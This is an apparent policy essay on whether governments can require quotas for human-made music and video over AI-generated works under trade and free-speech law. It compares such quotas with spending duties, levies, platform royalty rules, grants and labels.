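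A government could defend a quota by arguing that human-made and AI-generated works are not "like" each other, since trade rules forbid worse treatment only of like products or services. Panels usually consider physical characteristics, uses and consumers' preferences. The defence is weak on characteristics, because listeners often cannot hear the difference. It is stronger on preferences, because many people say they object to songs made with little human involvement. But MEOMURU's number one in Korea suggests that people's listening may differ from what they tell surveys.

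AI companies have a further argument in places such as the EU, which made no audiovisual commitments but did open its market in computer services. A company that sells a video generator could argue that it supplies a computer service and that the quota reduces demand for it. The government would reply that it regulates what broadcasters show, and that they may use any software they like for the rest of the schedule. This reply seems to weaken as the quota grows from a modest share of the schedule toward a ban.

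Article IV of GATT requires any quantitative rule on films to take the form of a screen quota, and the only kind it describes favours films by origin. Read literally, it allows a discriminatory quota but does not provide for one that treats all countries equally. A government could answer that Article IV exists to limit discrimination, so an origin-neutral rule needs no permission. It could also argue that Article IV covers only "exposed cinematograph film", which does not include digital files.

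If a quota broke a trade rule, its cultural purpose might not justify it, because neither GATT nor GATS has a general exception for culture. The 2005 UNESCO convention on cultural diversity supports national cultural measures and defines cultural expressions as those that "result from the creativity of individuals, groups and societies". That wording suits a quota for human-made media well. But the United States has not joined the convention, and the convention does not change its members' duties under other treaties.

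The simplest approach under trade law is to add a human-made test to an existing national quota, as the Society of Audiovisual Authors has proposed for European works. The reserved share would not change, so a foreign government would struggle to show a new injury to its producers, although services would pay more to comply.

### Reasons a court might accept

A quota also affects expression, because it makes a station or service carry work it might not have chosen. An AI system has no right to free speech in any of these legal systems, but the station does, as does a lyricist who uses Suno to sing their own lyrics.

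The most defensible reason for governments to prefer human-made work is probably cultural, that a society has an interest in people continuing to make and share its stories and songs. Courts have accepted similar reasoning for languages, though a language is easier to identify than human authorship. Some other reasons are much harder to defend. If the aim is honesty toward audiences, a label would achieve it with less interference. If the aim is creators' income, a subsidy would restrict nobody's choice of programmes, and in Europe *Fedicine* shows the danger of a purely economic justification. The CRTC's economic reason for its ruling on AI would therefore be a poor model for an EU law.

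European law is fairly receptive to such reasons. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets states license broadcasting and cinema, and permits limits on expression that are clearly set out in law and necessary for a legitimate aim. In *Demuth v. Switzerland* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the refusal of a licence for a television channel about cars, partly because Switzerland wanted programming to serve its culture and linguistic balance. A quota that leaves most of the schedule free should have a reasonable chance of being upheld. Its wording could be a bigger weakness than its aim, because a station cannot easily tell in advance what "substantially human made" requires, and a court might find the limit too unclear.

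Under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, a government that limits expression must show that the limit serves an important aim, is connected to that aim, and restricts expression no more than reasonably necessary. In *Ford v. Quebec* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring commercial signs to be in French only, but indicated that Quebec could require French to be markedly predominant. A minimum share for human-made work is closer to a predominance rule than to a French-only rule, because it leaves room for other work. The government would still have to show that human authorship is under threat, as Quebec could for French.

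The United States is the hardest place to defend a human-made quota. Much depends on whether a court thinks the rule is based on content. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, the Supreme Court treated a law requiring cable companies to carry local television stations as content-neutral, because the duty depended on how stations transmitted and not on what they broadcast. It upheld the law by five votes to four in 1997. Defenders of a quota would argue that it depends on how a work was made. Opponents would reply that the government prefers human work because it considers such work more valuable expression, which is a judgement about content. If the court agreed with the opponents, the government would need a compelling reason for the quota and would have to use the least restrictive means, and labels and subsidies would be obvious, less restrictive alternatives.

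Streaming services could also cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's material, and that a state may not interfere simply to get a better balance of speech. A human-made quota for a service's recommendations would therefore very probably fail in court.

Broadcast radio and television are more open to regulation because the government licenses scarce frequencies. From the early 1970s until 1996, the Prime Time Access Rule limited how much network programming large-city stations could show in the evening. A federal appeals court upheld it in 1971. The rule limited programmes by source rather than message, which makes it a useful precedent for requiring a share of broadcasts to be human-made. But the precedent is old, and judges may give less weight to scarcity now that audiences have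 so many alternatives.

American law gives the government more freedom in funding speech than in regulating it. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required a federal arts agency to consider decency when awarding grants. A programme that paid only for human-made work would therefore be much easier to defend than a quota, as long as it did not use the money to punish particular opinions.

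## Choosing between a quota and other measures

A legislature can also support human-made work by funding it, requiring companies to fund it, or telling audiences which work is human-made. These measures share some of a quota's aims, and several of them don't require anyone to know how each song or film was made.

### Making services spend

An expenditure obligation requires a company to spend a set share of its revenue on protected work. In Broadcasting Regulatory Policy 2026-96, the CRTC (2026) set the share at 25% for Canadian broadcasting groups and 15% for streaming services not owned by a Canadian broadcaster. The biggest Canadian groups had previously owed between 30% and 45%. Groups with less than $25 million in annual Canadian revenue would owe nothing, and those below $100 million could mostly choose how to spend their share.

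Larger services would have less choice. One with $500 million in Canadian revenue would owe $75 million a year, subject to these conditions:

- It would pay $25 million, or 5% of revenue, as a base contribution to production and news funds. In Canada Media Fund's *CMF welcomes CRTC decision on Canadian programming expenditures* (2026), that fund puts its own share at 2% of revenue, or $10 million.
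- It would pay $7.75 million, or 1.55% of revenue, to support channels of exceptional public importance, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.
- It would spend at least $22.5 million on programmes in which a Canadian broadcaster or independent producer owns more than half of the copyright.
- It would spend at least $22.5 million on French-language programmes, half of it on new ones.

The same dollar can count under more than one heading. For example, a new French-language series majority-owned by a Quebec producer would count toward the last two.

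The regulator needs to know the service's revenue, which it gets from an annual return, and what the service spent on certified programmes. If the service spends too little on majority-Canadian programmes, it pays the difference to the Canada Media Fund. A mistake therefore costs the service money, but no programme loses its audience.

The duty has a large gap as a measure for human-made work, because it counts payments for Canadian programmes, and a programme can qualify as Canadian even if AI does the composing, editing, design and camerawork. Dubbing is an exception, because its cost counts only if the service uses "Canadian human resources". The CRTC also excludes revenue from user-generated content, so the duty would not apply to much of the income of a platform like YouTube, where anyone can upload AI-generated work.

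There is no evidence yet of what the 15% would achieve. The CRTC still had to write conditions for each company when the government told it to back down in June. *'Nothing further to report'* (Legree, 2026) describes a September court filing that confirmed Ottawa's plan to end the payments.

The decision contains some evidence about incentives. Since 2017, several Canadian groups had earned a 25% credit for spending on programmes by French speakers outside Quebec and English speakers inside it. Over five years, the French-language share of spending on such programmes rose from 2.8% to 3.6%, while the English-language share fell from 0.4% to 0.1%. The CRTC called the credit ineffective and replaced it with a 2% guideline for large groups. The French-language results were better than that judgment suggests, but the English-language decline is a reason to be wary of relying on a bonus for hiring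 people.

The EU's audiovisual directive lets governments impose similar duties. France requires large streaming services to spend at least 20% of their French revenue on European and French works. Denmark charges 2% of Danish revenue, plus 3% if a service invests less than 5% in Danish productions. French-speaking Belgium will require up to 9.5%, the rate Netflix challenged. The directive's definition of a European work does not mention AI, so schemes that rely on that definition have the same gap.

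### Levies and royalty funds

A levy takes money from the companies that profit from AI and gives it to creators. There is a precedent in the American recording industry. In 1942 the American Federation of Musicians called on its members to stop recording, because records were replacing live bands. The dispute led to a fund into which record companies paid a set amount for each record, based on its size and price. The union spent the money on free concerts in the United States and Canada, paying the musicians union rates.

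*Protecting Human Creativity in AI-Generated Music*, a 2024 article by Jacques and Flynn in GRUR International, proposes a British scheme for AI music. Companies that sell music generators would pay a lump sum, based either on the prompts and outputs of users with UK internet addresses or on UK subscription fees. A trust run by musicians' organisations would award grants, giving priority to the genres that AI replaces most. Rights holders would let the companies train on their work, but could still sue if an output copied a song.

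Jacques and Flynn prefer this to a levy paid out by collecting societies, which the legal scholar Martin Senftleben has proposed. They reasonably object that collecting societies act only for their members and tend to favour popular ones, but the trustees would also come from membership organisations. Grants do have a practical advantage. If a generator earned £20 million in UK subscriptions and paid 5%, the fund would have £1 million. Sharing that equally among 100,000 musicians would give each of them £10, whereas grants of £10,000 would support 100 projects.

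A levy spares officials from deciding which songs are AI-generated, but the fund still has to decide who is a human creator. If it paid by the number of registered songs, it would reward people who register hundreds of generated ones, which Korean auditors suspect some composers of doing. Grants avoid most of this problem because a panel can meet 100 applicants. Senftleben's version of the levy might exempt people who use AI to make new works of their own, and officials would then again have to decide whose work counts as their own.

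A more recent proposal covers all AI models and the whole EU. The think tank Open Future suggests in *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) that companies selling access to AI models pay a percentage of their EU revenue into one fund. Most of the money would go to creators and rights holders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers and a fixed share for libraries, archives and public broadcasters. In exchange, creators would lose the right to opt out of training for anything they publish openly, but they could still keep work behind a paywall and license it.

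Open Future does not specify the percentages. It consulted the AI developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs, and Mistral had already called for a European content levy. Developers might well accept a predictable charge in return for legal certainty. This would be a poor bargain for a musician who objects to AI training on principle, because they would be paid but lose the ability to refuse.

The idea has some political support. Pyo reports that KOMCA's chairman wants platforms that profit from AI music to return part of the revenue to the creators whose work trained the models. Germany and ten other countries urged the European Commission in November to propose new copyright legislation for AI, according to Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026). A compulsory EU-wide levy would need such a law.

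Evidence on how companies respond comes from older charges. France has taxed music streaming services at 1.2% of revenue since 2024 to fund its national music centre. Spotify withdrew its support from two French festivals. Jacques and Flynn say that streaming taxes have led to higher subscription fees, but that prices did not rise immediately across services. Some of the cost probably falls on listeners and some on the musicians the tax is meant to help.

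### Platforms that change whom they pay

On 4 December 2026 YouTube announced that fully AI-generated songs would no longer earn royalties from YouTube Music and YouTube Premium subscriptions. These songs can still earn advertising money, and musicians who use AI to help write or produce a song keep their subscription royalties. YouTube identifies fully AI-generated songs using its own technology, uploaders' disclosures and watermarks (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*).

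Subscription services commonly pool royalty money and divide it by share of plays, so every play of an AI-generated track makes the other shares smaller. Suppose AI tracks get 2% of plays, which is within the range Deezer reports. Excluding them raises everyone else's payment by about 2%, so an artist who earned $5,000 gets $102 more. That is consistent with what Waleed Diab of YouTube has said, that the financial impact on artists had not been significant so far. If AI tracks reached 30% of plays, excluding them would raise the same artist's payment by 43%.

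The rule is therefore a kind of insurance, and it took effect without a law. Constantin reports that record companies had lobbied for it for months and also want Spotify to adopt it. A platform can drop such a rule as easily as adopt it.

If YouTube wrongly classifies a track as fully AI, the musician loses income, while the platform loses little. The boundary between fully AI and AI-assisted music is also unclear. A song with human lyrics and a generated tune and voice might count as either, and an uploader with a popular generated track has a reason to add a human verse so that it counts as assisted.

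Tidal is stricter and will begin rejecting and removing fully AI-generated tracks on 9 December. YouTube is also recommending low-quality AI music less often and labelling songs in which AI played a significant part. It will be hard to tell which of these changes affected listening.

### Public money for people's work

A public fund can require human authorship as a condition of its grants, and that condition would be easier to defend in an American court than a quota.

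A funder can also check whether a work is human-made more easily than a regulator can. It meets the applicants before the work exists, can read early drafts, and can hold back the last payment until it has seen the result. If it wrongly suspects someone of using AI, that person loses a grant but can still release the work and get it played. A writer who works alone can still fool the funder.

Canada's film tax credit favours human work without a rule on AI, because it pays 25% of qualifying labour costs. The $2 million drama described earlier has $960,000 of qualifying labour and earns a credit of $240,000. If the producer uses AI and cuts that labour to $400,000, the credit drops to $100,000, and no official has to establish what the AI did. But the producer saves $560,000 in wages and loses only $140,000 of the credit. Using AI still saves money if it costs less than 75 cents for each dollar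 of wages it replaces, so a credit of this size would slow the replacement of crews only where AI costs nearly as much as they do.

The evidence that subsidies work is suggestive at best. New Zealand's music and Korea's films both revived while receiving public money, but other things changed in both countries at the same time.

Public money also depends on each year's budget. Geist reports that Ottawa is replacing the streaming services' payments with $600 million for a single year, ending in March 2027. The government divided the money largely as the CRTC had in 2024, but the total is much larger than the regulator expected the services to pay.

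### Labels and how listeners respond

A label restricts nobody and leaves the choice to the audience. Like a quota, it requires knowing how a work was made, but errors usually do less harm. A musician whose work is wrongly labelled as machine-made may still lose fans and reputation. If a machine-made song goes unlabelled, listeners may reasonably assume that a human made it.

There is a case for telling people, since Deezer's figures suggest that many listeners have AI-generated tracks in their playlists without knowing it.

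It is less clear that they would then stop listening. In experiments published in 2023, Shank and colleagues told some participants that a piece of music was by an AI composer and others that it was by a human. People liked classical pieces less if they believed an AI had composed them, but the information made no difference to how much they liked electronic music. Participants rated short excerpts, and people may behave differently when a song they already enjoy turns out to be generated.

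MEOMURU's number one in Korea suggests that some listeners do not mind AI music, although it is unclear how many of its listeners knew how it was made. Deezer's low share of AI listening is weak evidence for labels, because the company also keeps those tracks out of recommendations. Researchers could learn more from Deezer's new filter for AI music. If many users switch it on and leave it on, that would be better evidence of a preference than a survey answer.

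### One streaming service, three kinds of paperwork

Suppose a government is choosing between three measures for a video service with 5,000 titles and $60 million in annual revenue. It could set a 30% human-made quota for the service's catalogue, require the service to spend 10% of revenue on wages and fees for creative work, or levy 2% of revenue for a creators' fund. The rates are only illustrative.

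If the quota covered the whole catalogue, the service could probably meet it with films released before 2022, because their release dates are enough to show that they qualify. If the law instead applied the 30% only to the 1,800 newer titles, 540 would have to qualify. If each title needed signed declarations from eight people, such as the director, writer, editor and composer, the service would have to collect 4,320 declarations. At 15 minutes each, that would take one employee about seven months. Most of the signatories would have worked for other companies, often abroad.

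The spending duty comes to $6 million. The service could meet it with four productions that each pay 60 people an average of $25,000. The records cover 240 people, and the producers already need those records for tax.

| | Human-made quota | Duty to spend on wages and fees | Levy on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount required | 540 of 1,800 newer titles | $6 million | $1.2 million |
| Main records | 4,320 declarations, with drafts or session files if audited | Payroll and contracts for 240 people | Audited revenue |
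| Who else can confirm them | Often nobody | Banks, tax office, the people paid | Accountant, tax office |
| If records are wrong | Service may miss the quota; honest producers may lose their place | Service pays the shortfall | Service pays the difference |

The quota would cost less after the first year, especially if services shared one certificate for each title. But evidence of compliance would still be weaker than evidence of payment, because the payer and the recipient both record a payment and have opposite interests in the amount, while working without AI leaves no comparable record.

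Errors also do less damage under the two payment rules. Under a quota, if a service has 545 qualifying titles and an auditor rejects ten, the service falls below the required 540 and has broken the law. Under a payment rule, if an auditor rejects $100,000 of wages, the service owes $100,000.

The spending duty also has difficulties. A service that only licenses finished films has no payroll, so it would have to get cost reports from producers and count its share of the wages. If it paid 10% of a film's budget and the film's wages were $1.2 million, it could count $120,000. Paying a single star $4 million would meet two thirds of the duty, but the law could prevent this by capping the amount that counts for each person.

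A payslip shows that a writer earned a fee, not that the writer wrote the script. That hardly matters if the aim is to support writers' income, but if the aim is to keep people writing, a service could meet the duty while models did most of the work. The levy is the simplest measure to check, but it guarantees even less about what ends up on the service, which could fill its catalogue with generated titles and pay the same $1.2 million.

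### What money does not buy

None of the payment rules requires a service to show viewers the work it has paid for. A service could commission four dramas, list them where no one looks, and still comply fully. The CRTC seems to have seen this problem, because it published its prominence framework on the same day as its spending rules. In the spending decision, it described diverse Canadian programming as a meaningful choice for viewers, "assuming such programming is made discoverable".

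The case for a quota is strongest on radio. Some French stations dropped French songs almost entirely outside the regulated hours, and paying more into a fund would not have put those songs on air. With a quota, new singers reach listeners who did not know to look for their songs, and some of those listeners may buy concert tickets. The airplay also brings in royalties without a separate fund.

The American musicians' fund of the 1940s is a partial counterexample, because it spent its money on concerts, which gave musicians an audience as well as wages. A modern fund could do the same with tours and festivals, but it would reach far fewer people than a radio station does. It would also leave recorded music, where most people now hear new songs, to AI generators and streaming services.

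A catalogue quota has much less of this advantage, because a service need not recommend the titles it offers. It also requires much harder proof than a spending duty. For a video service like the one above, a spending duty combined with a prominence rule for the works it pays for would probably help creators more than a 30% catalogue quota. Radio stations and television channels decide what everyone hears or sees at a given hour, so for them no payment is a substitute for reserved airtime.
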